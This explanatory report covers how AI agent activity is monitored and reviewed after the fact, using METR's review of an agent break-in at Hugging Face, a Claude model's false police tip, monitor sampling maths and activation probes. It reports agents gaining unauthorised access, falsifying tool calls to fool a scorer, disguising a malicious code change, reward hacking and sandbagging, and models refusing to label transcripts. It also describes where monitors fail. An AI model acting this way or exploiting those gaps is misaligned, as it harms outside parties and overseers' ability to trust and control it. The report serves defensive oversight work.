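OpenAI uses ExploitGym to measure the most that a model can do, so it ran the test without the safeguards in its products. Those include classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, a feature that works much like Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work instead of research runs. That left the research runs to general security tools, which could detect odd network traffic but not what an agent was planning.

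The purpose of the test justified only part of this. A classifier that stops an agent from writing attacks would spoil a measurement of how well it writes them. But a monitor that only reads the transcript, and alerts a person when an agent leaves its test environment, would not have affected the scores of agents that stayed inside. OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to training and evaluation runs, and reports that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

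### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in free model credits, which comes to

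$400,000 / 1,300 ≈ $308

per transcript. That is about fifteen times the $20.60 that one reading of the ten-hour example costs on Fable 5.2.

OpenAI first allowed the investigators to process 40 million tokens a minute. It raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. METR did not publish the average length of a transcript, so assume two million tokens, as in the ten-hour example. The collection then contains 2.6 billion tokens, and at the highest rate one pass takes

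2.6 billion / 400 million per minute = 6.5 minutes.

A pass would take about 14 minutes at one of the two lower limits and about 65 minutes at the other. The true average may well exceed two million tokens, but even at five million, a pass at the highest rate would take only about 16 minutes.

Reading everything once therefore took very little of the six days, and most of the effort went into repeated questioning. The single reading was probably a small part of the bill as well. It would cost about $21,000 at $8 per million new input tokens, the December price of GPT-6.2 Astra, though METR used an older model whose price may have differed.

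The investigators ran twelve passes over the full collection, one for each kind of behaviour they were looking for, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn someone. For every stretch of text that fitted in its context window, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, returned to the transcripts for context, and wrote reports. At the assumed length, the twelve passes come to 31 billion tokens, or 78 minutes of reading at the highest rate. In one pass, the investigators found three to six agents that had briefly considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

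A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read the same collection once. METR considers a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time it had. But the investigators still had to read their agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. For three of the twelve passes, they ran out of time to read and use much of the final output, a problem that a higher token limit would not have eased.

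### Finding the relevant transcripts

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Reading 20,000 transcripts at $308 each would have cost more than $6 million, so somebody had to choose which ones to read. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion.

METR tested this selection by drawing 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three among the 285 transcripts. OpenAI found the writers of six with a more careful search, and its larger sample suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the attack activity. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every agent that had used the main board, which produced most of the final collection. When METR repeated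 the test, it traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the collection.

The test worked because the message board was a record separate from the transcripts. Most reviewers have no such record, so they can't easily tell how much a search has missed.

Anthropic had the same problem that summer. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search, run by an AI agent, of about 141,000 transcripts. The search found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, but it missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January.

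Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious. At METR's cost per transcript, this second stage would have cost $2.8 billion, so it must have been far less thorough than METR's review. It is reassuring that the search found all four known cases, but four are too few to measure its recall.

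### Gaps and false entries in the record

Even the right transcripts can be incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, because some ended early and others had lost recent steps when the agent's computing environment reset. The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened, so METR had to reconstruct the times from moments when an agent had seen the clock. In a test on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. An operator can spare later reviewers this work by recording the time of every step.

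False entries are harder to deal with. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, agents had falsified tool calls, so the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read their transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

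OpenAI's technical report states that no tampering attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, though the two may refer to different runs, since OpenAI makes the statement while discussing behaviour during training. In either case, a reviewer should compare the transcript with records that the agent can't reach, such as network logs.

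METR learned of the falsified entries only on its third visit. An earlier pass for deception had missed them, and the investigators added a separate pass for tampering after follow-up work turned up examples. The new pass also missed some cases, including those of the agent that had started the main message board. Reviewers can run new checks after the fact, but only for problems they think to look for.

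### Errors by the analysis agents

METR warns that its own analysis agents may have made mistakes that nobody caught. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' work was hard to check because short excerpts made little sense without context, and their reports were long and often did not highlight the most important findings. Unlike researchers who test AI auditors on labelled transcripts, METR had no correct answers to compare the agents' work against, so it could not calculate an error rate.

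The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR suspects that its account of the agents' deception may therefore be too charitable.

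The third concern is that the analysis agents may have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR worried that reading the transcripts might make it more likely to side with the other agents. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but were not confident they would have recognized one. Using another developer's model for some of the passes would reduce this risk, though that model could share some of the same blind spots.

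METR got somewhat better results by changing its prompts, but it still believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Its broad findings, such as the number of agents involved, are based on many transcripts and the message board, so a few mistakes would not change them much. Judgments about what one agent intended are more vulnerable to error, because they may depend on one model's interpretation of a few passages.

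### A false tip to the police

A much simpler incident also went unnoticed for a long time. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

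CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, most of the delay came before the discovery, and Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of it.

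The police hadn't known about it until then. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The spam filter had prevented any harm to the case long before Anthropic reviewed the session.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour. One was submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and some of the others involved getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved and described the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

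The tip was easier to understand than the attack on Hugging Face, which took a long investigation. The harmful step was a single form submission, and a monitor could have detected it from that step and the name of the website. A nightly review might have let Anthropic withdraw the tip the next morning, before a detective had spent much time on it. To keep the tip from reaching the website, Anthropic would have needed a check before submission or a rule against submitting forms on real sites.

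### Explanation, repair and prevention

Late review works well for explaining an incident. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. An operator can use both findings before the next test, by removing impossible tasks or watching agents more closely when they have been stuck for a long time.

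METR traced the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Someone who saw only their actions might conclude instead that they wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. The motive affects the fix, because moving the answers somewhere safer would not remove a motive to attack the scorer.

Repairs can begin before an attack is fully explained. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, but a few successes were enough to build a path into Hugging Face. Once OpenAI knew which actions had worked, it could remove the agents' footholds and report the software flaws to the developer.

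Reviews can also lead to better monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is stricter than auto mode's response, but losing a test run usually does less harm than interrupting a customer's project.

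None of this helps the people affected by the first incident, because OpenAI could shut down its agents in July but could not undo their access to Hugging Face's private data. When review happens after the session, the evasion window covers the whole session plus any delay before the review begins.

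## Reading only a sample: how much a random check can catch

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost about $308 per transcript, and few operators could pay that for every session their agents run. They can instead read a random sample of the steps or sessions.

### Sampling steps

Suppose a monitor reads each step with probability p, and a session contains m bad steps, any one of which would reveal the problem. The monitor skips a given bad step with probability 1 − p. If it draws each step independently, it skips all m of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that it reads at least one is

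1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p at 5%, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad step is 5% if there is one bad step, 51% if there are 14 and 95% if there are 59. In the ten-hour example, 14 steps take about eight minutes and 59 take 35 minutes. A 5% sample will probably reveal an agent that misbehaves for half an hour, but will probably miss one that deletes a database with a single command.

The monitor also misjudges some of what it reads. If its recall is r, it catches a given bad step with probability p·r, and the chance of at least one catch is 1 − (1 − p·r)ᵐ. At 80% recall, an even chance of a catch requires 17 bad steps, and a 95% chance requires 74. The formula assumes that the monitor's errors are independent. If the monitor never recognizes a certain kind of misconduct, sampling more steps won't help catch it.

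Reading at regular intervals works better when the bad steps come in a row. A monitor that reads every twentieth step, from a random starting point, has a 70% chance of hitting a run of 14 bad steps and is certain to hit a run of 20. The risk is that the agent's work may repeat at the same interval. For example, if the agent runs its tests every twentieth step, the monitor may read nothing but test results.

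Reading 5% of the ten-hour session with Fable 5.2 costs about $1, while reading all of it with Haiku 5.5 costs about $0.28. If the session contains a single bad step, a perfect reader of the sample has a 5% chance of catching it, so Haiku can match that with a recall of only 5%. Haiku would probably raise more false alarms, though, because it judges twenty times as many steps. Sampling makes more sense when each reading is expensive, as it is when a person does it. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about six minutes per step, or five hours for the sample and 100 hours for the whole session.

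### Sampling whole sessions

An operator can spend the same budget on reading 5% of the sessions from beginning to end. A bad session then has a 5% chance of being in the sample, however many bad steps it contains:

| Bad steps in the session | 5% of steps, perfect recall | 5% of steps, 80% recall | 5% of sessions, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
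| 59 | 95% | 91% | 5% |

Sampling steps does better in the table, but the table assumes that one bad step is enough to reveal the problem. To catch the leak described earlier, a reader has to see two steps, because the agent copies customer records at step 100 and emails them at step 900. A 5% sample of steps has a 0.05², or one-in-400, chance of including both. A 5% sample of whole sessions has a one-in-20 chance of including both, along with the user's instructions and everything in between.

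The gap narrows if the monitor can open the rest of a session whenever a sampled step looks odd. If sampling either of the two steps is enough to trigger this, the chance of finding the leak rises to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

Session sampling is also better suited to finding repeated mistakes than single incidents. If an agent makes the same mistake in 59 sessions, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When a share q of sessions is bad, a random sample of n sessions contains none with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. An operator who finds no problems in a random sample of 500 sessions can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.6%, provided the reader would have recognized a problem. Among 10,000 sessions, there could still be up to 60 bad ones.

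A random check needs a very large sample to catch very rare behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 public conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. Five newer OpenAI models wrote new final replies, and a judge model graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. With a sample of that size, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

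The sample also has to resemble the work the operator cares about. The rates Sheahan and Carroll measured predicted those in OpenAI's real traffic to within a factor of about three or four on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. The public conversations were mostly short chats with little tool use, so even a large sample of them provides little information about how agents behave in long sessions.

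### Steps that nobody reads

With a 5% sample, the evasion window never closes for the other 95% of the steps or sessions.

When an agent repeats its misbehaviour, reading a sample of steps can still limit the damage. If every step is bad and the monitor reads each sampled step immediately, the first bad step it reads is on average the twentieth, about 12 minutes into the misbehaviour in the ten-hour example. Making the agent wait for a verdict on that step would stop it from taking effect, but the earlier steps would already have done so.

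If the operator keeps the unread transcripts, a reviewer can still read a session later when a customer complains about it or a security tool raises an alert.

### Choosing what to read first

A random sample gives every session the same chance of being read, even though some are more suspicious than others. Simple features, such as whether the agent contacted an unfamiliar server, take almost no computation to record for every session. An operator with a fixed budget can use these features to choose which sessions the monitor reads.

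The best order follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. For a session with features x, the likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = P(x | bad) / P(x | harmless),

which measures how much more common those features are among bad sessions than among harmless ones. The lemma implies that among all rules that select the same share of harmless sessions, choosing those with the highest ratios captures the most bad ones. The same order suits a fixed reading budget, because the odds that a session is bad equal Λ(x) multiplied by the overall odds. If some sessions cost much more to read than others, the operator should rank them by the chance of a catch per dollar.

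Suppose an operator has 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad, and can afford to read 500. It knows whether the agent contacted an unfamiliar server and whether a security tool blocked any of its actions:

| Features of the session | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfamiliar server and a blocked action | 30 | 99 | 30 |
| unfamiliar server only | 30 | 495 | 6 |
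| blocked action only | 20 | 1,980 | 1 |
| neither | 20 | 7,326 | 0.27 |

A random sample of 500 sessions would contain five bad ones on average. If the monitor instead reads all 129 sessions in the top row and 371 of the 525 in the next, those 500 would include about 51 bad ones. A feature that is common among bad sessions helps less when many harmless sessions share it. Half of the bad sessions include a blocked action, but so do 2,079 harmless ones, so 500 random sessions with a blocked action would include only about 12 bad ones.

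A fixed ranking would skip the 20 bad sessions in the bottom row, and others like them, every week. A random sample gives each session some chance of being read, so it is sensible to keep part of the budget random. If the operator chooses 400 sessions by ratio and 100 at random, the expected number of bad sessions read falls from 51 to 46, but the operator gets some evidence about what the ranking misses. OpenAI's internal monitoring similarly includes a 5% random sample of unflagged activity.

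In practice, nobody knows the true ratios, so the operator has to estimate them from labelled examples. OpenAI has a method called LASER for choosing conversations to evaluate, which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models. The name stands for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and a logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns such a list into a probability. A recursive search with these parts would typically run as follows, though OpenAI's version may differ in its details:

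1. A model converts every conversation into an embedding.
2. A reasoning model reads a small initial sample and labels each conversation as harmless or problematic.
3. The logistic classifier learns from those labels and scores all the unread conversations.
4. The reasoning model reads and labels the conversations with the highest scores.
5. The classifier learns from the new labels, and the last two steps repeat until the budget runs out.

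The model, which needs more compute than the formula, reads only a small part of the data, while the formula covers all of it. The formula estimates the odds that a conversation is problematic. Those odds rise with the likelihood ratio, so ranking conversations by this estimate approximates the order given by the lemma.

The search depends heavily on its first examples. If a problem occurs in one conversation in 10,000, an initial random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no case of it, which leaves the classifier with no examples of the problem to train on. One embedding can hardly represent a long agent session of two million tokens, so the operator would probably have to compute embeddings for steps or segments instead.

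A simpler arrangement has no loop. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that is assessed by Safety Reasoner, its internal reasoning model.

Targeted selection finds more cases, but it makes them look more common than they are. In the example above, about 10% of the sessions in the targeted sample are bad, compared with 1% overall. To estimate how common misbehaviour is, an operator should use the random part of the sample or correct for the ranking used to select the rest.

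### Testing AI auditors on labelled transcripts

All these calculations depend on the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, which an operator can measure only on transcripts whose correct labels are already known. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of concern.

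Most of the labels concern reward hacking or sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or ignoring its rules. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to build a system that solves programming problems but instead altered the scoring function so that every answer passed. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

METR found 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking, mostly by searching for unusual scores and words such as "cheating". It found no natural cases of the most serious kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. A second model then edited the transcripts to remove any mention of the instruction.

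The monitors read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated in every piece, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. In 2025, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%. METR chose that rate because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. Most monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes, which left few useful settings for the alarm threshold.

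A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, partly in response to METR's doubts about its own analysis agents. Using a prompt close to the original, they retested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and added the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

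Detection of reward hacking improved, but detection of sandbagging barely changed, probably because evidence of sandbagging is often missing. Reward hacking usually leaves traces in the agent's code, while an agent that sandbags may look just like a weaker model. METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning reduced detection of sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across many tasks, because some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a single transcript.

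Results may be worse in real deployments. The prompted sandbagging was often obvious, and there were few natural cases of reward hacking. Most of the collection has also been public since October 2025, so some of it may be in newer models' training data.

Two of the newer models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but it would have made the comparison with the earlier test less exact. An operator should check for refusals before relying on a model as a monitor.

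### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

If a share π of sessions is bad, and the monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of its alarms that are correct is

π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f).

In the reviewed part of MALT, 62% of the transcripts contain a behaviour of concern. At a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 96% of the alarms would be correct. Bad sessions are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, and the same monitor then performs very differently. For 100,000 sessions:

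| Share of sessions that are bad | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 8 | about 5,000 | 0.16% |

When one session in 1,000 is bad, reviewers read about 62 false alarms for each bad session they find, and they still miss 20 of every 100 bad sessions. A lower alarm threshold would catch more of them but also add false alarms.

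For half of the alarms to be correct at that frequency, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%. MALT is too small to show whether a monitor meets this standard. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,014 harmless transcripts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%.

A second check removes many of the false alarms. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers wrote their grading instructions with Claude Fable and tested them on 100 randomly chosen runs. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another developer, sceptically check the cases flagged as severe. Suppose such a verifier clears 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real cases, roughly the trade-off in auto mode's second stage. In the row for 0.1%, 72 real cases and about 250 false alarms would remain. A team of reviewers could manage that many, but 28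 of the 100 bad sessions would be missed.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can tolerate individual errors as long as the operator knows how frequent they are. The share of sessions that the monitor flags, a, combines real cases and false alarms:

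a = π·r + (1 − π)·f,

so the share of bad sessions is

π = (a − f) / (r − f).

If the monitor flags 5,750 of 100,000 sessions, with r at 80% and f at 5%, the formula gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%. The operator can calculate this without knowing which alarms were real.

For rare behaviour, however, a small error in the false-positive rate f can ruin the estimate. A rate of 5%, measured on 1,014 harmless transcripts, could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.3%. An estimate that 1% of sessions are bad could then be anything from zero to 2.7%. When a tenth of sessions are bad, the same uncertainty gives a range of about 8 to 12%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds best for fairly common behaviour.

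Human review can make the estimate usable for rarer behaviour. If people check a random 200 of the 5,750 alarms, they should find about 28 real cases. That would narrow the estimate to between 0.7% and 1.3%, assuming recall is 80%. No person could read 200 full sessions of 1,000 steps at six minutes per step, so the monitor has to cite the steps behind each alarm.

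## Detectors on the model's internal activity: Gemini and Claude

Operators review only a sample of agent activity because a capable monitor is too expensive to run on all of it. An activation probe can check every token at almost no cost because it reuses calculations the agent's model already makes.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, its activation, which reflects both the token and the text before it. A linear probe turns an activation h into a score:

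s = w·h + b.

In this formula, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. If h were (2, −1, 0.5), w were (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b were −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. A higher score means stronger evidence of what the probe is meant to detect.

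To find w and b, developers start with examples that people or another model has labelled as harmful or harmless. They run the examples through the language model, which stays unchanged, and record the activations. Then they adjust w and b until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate how much computation it takes to monitor Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor built on a small, four-billion-parameter model needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe would score all two million tokens of the ten-hour session with the computation the small model uses to read 94 tokens.

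The delay is also tiny. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that copying out one layer's activations added no measurable delay when an agent's model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight at once. These figures exclude the probe's own calculation, which is short.

Because each activation reflects the earlier text, a probe applied at step 900 may detect the influence of step 100 without a separate record of it. This works only while step 100 is in the agent's context. After compaction, the activations depend on the summary, so if the summary omits a rule, a probe can't help detect that the agent broke it.

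### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe produces one score per token, and the operator needs one verdict per prompt or session. The simplest method is to average the scores. Suppose 200 consecutive tokens reveal an attack and score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the alarm sounds above zero:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| average of all tokens | 0.2, alarm | −0.999, no alarm |
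| highest single token | 5, alarm | 5, alarm |
| highest average of ten tokens in a row | 5, alarm | 5, alarm |

The 200 telling tokens make up 20% of the short text but only 0.02% of the long one, so the harmless tokens obscure their signal. The same dilution weakens text classifiers on long inputs.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but raises more false alarms as the text grows, because a running maximum can never fall. If one harmless token in a million scores 5 by chance, and these flukes are independent, a text of 1,000 harmless tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering the alarm. For a million tokens the chance is 63%, and for the two million of the ten-hour session it is 86%.

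A single fluke doesn't push the rolling average over the threshold, because one score of 5 and nine of −1 average −0.4. Two flukes have to occur within ten tokens of each other. If flukes were independent, the chance of this in a million tokens would be about one in 100,000. The true rate would be higher because flukes cluster, since neighbouring tokens often belong to the same phrase.

### Gemini: detecting requests for cyberattacks

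Google DeepMind faced this problem when it built probes to detect users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that classify users' prompts using activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming.

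The team trained most of its probes on just 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. For the long tests, it surrounded short requests with software code to make prompts of up to about a million tokens. It set each probe's alarm threshold on short prompts, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The last column below combines all the tests with these weights, including some that the table leaves out:

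| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Probe, weighted average | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Probe, maximum | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Probe, rolling average | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Probe, weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
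| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.7% |

The plain average missed almost every long attack, although it caught most of the short ones. The weighted average comes from an attention probe, which learns to give relevant tokens more weight. It did little better, because the small weights of a million ordinary tokens still add up. If 200 relevant tokens each had 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they would account for only 2% of the score.

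The probe that used the maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Two other probes that used maxima flagged 82% and 7.8% of them, so the training and design of the probe also matter. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the team had set the thresholds on short prompts, where high scores are less likely to occur by chance.

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling average for further tests. It takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. They also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts, which worked slightly better but raised the cost of training 22-fold, partly because the activations do not all fit in the processors' memory at once. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at designs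 that take a maximum. Its best probe had a weighted error of 2.5%.

The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error. Flash's advantage was greatest on harder attacks. In conversations that turned harmful over several turns, the rolling-average probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%. When another model had disguised the requests, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. An agent's session is more like a conversation of many turns than a single prompt, so these results are a reason for caution about using such a probe on agents.

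The probe can also classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini's public services.

### Claude: a probe in front of a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers try to stop users from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous generation checked prompts and responses separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a single classifier that reads each response together with its prompt, which made attacks harder to disguise but used 50% more compute.

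They then put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The small classifier costs about a third as much and reads everything, and the main one reads only the roughly 10% of exchanges that the small one flags. As in auto mode, the first stage can afford to flag a lot because the second rechecks it. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe:

| System | Relative cost | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
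|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reads everything | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The two-stage design was 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier. Much of the saving came from newer models and faster software, and the updated main classifier alone cut the cost to a third. The first stage read all the traffic, so it made up about 77% of the remaining cost. The probe removed nearly all of that and made the system about eight times cheaper again, or roughly 40 times cheaper than the single classifier.

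The probe reads the activations of every layer, which worked better than reading only some layers. It scores each token as Claude writes it and keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. The system stores only one number between tokens, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. An answer may be harmless for 500 tokens and harmful for the next 100, but all 600 are labeled harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to raise alarms at harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token a weight proportional to eᶻ, where z is the average score over the latest 16 tokens. A token with z = 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3, so the probe is barely penalized for treating the opening as harmless. The same rule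 heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the main classifier, and the final score combined both scores, weighting the probe's slightly more. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, slightly more than the 0.036% of the two-classifier system, but the probe greatly reduced the cost. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the version it published in 2025, although the earlier systems in the table had already brought the rate well below 0.38%.

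Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours looking for weaknesses in the final system. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last three rows of the table are based on only two, five and one such weaknesses, too few to show which of those systems is the most robust.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 39% of harmless sessions as long as the ten-hour example would include at least one refusal, if each of the 1,000 steps counted as a query and the errors were independent. The tests that compared the probe with other classifiers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, or ten steps of that session. Kramár and colleagues used the highest value of a similar running average on their long prompts, and it flagged 13.6% of the harmless ones. Their probe was trained differently, so Anthropic's may do better, but an operator would have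 to test it on full-length sessions.

### From misuse to misbehaviour by the agent

Both companies built these probes to detect harmful requests or answers in conversations with users. But an agent can misbehave on a harmless request, and the evidence is then in how it carries out the work.

Reward hacking is one such case. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, reward hacked in 50 to 96% of their runs on three agent benchmarks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compared the models' average activations on different kinds of simple, invented code examples. The difference between the averages gave a direction that could serve as w in a probe. The researchers checked what this direction represented by looking for the internet passages that scored highest on it. One passage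 described computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during speed tests.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking missed by monitors that read the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training examples. The range of 50 to 96% measures how often the models hacked, not how many hacks the probes caught. Hacking here includes a broad set of behaviour, from copying remembered solutions to reasoning about hidden tests.

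When misbehaviour is this common, a much smaller share of alarms are false. If half of all runs are bad, 94% of the alarms from a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate are correct, compared with 1.6% when one run in 1,000 is bad. But an operator can hardly pause half of all runs. Goodfire suggests also using the alarms to find faulty tasks that invite cheating, so that developers can fix them before further training.

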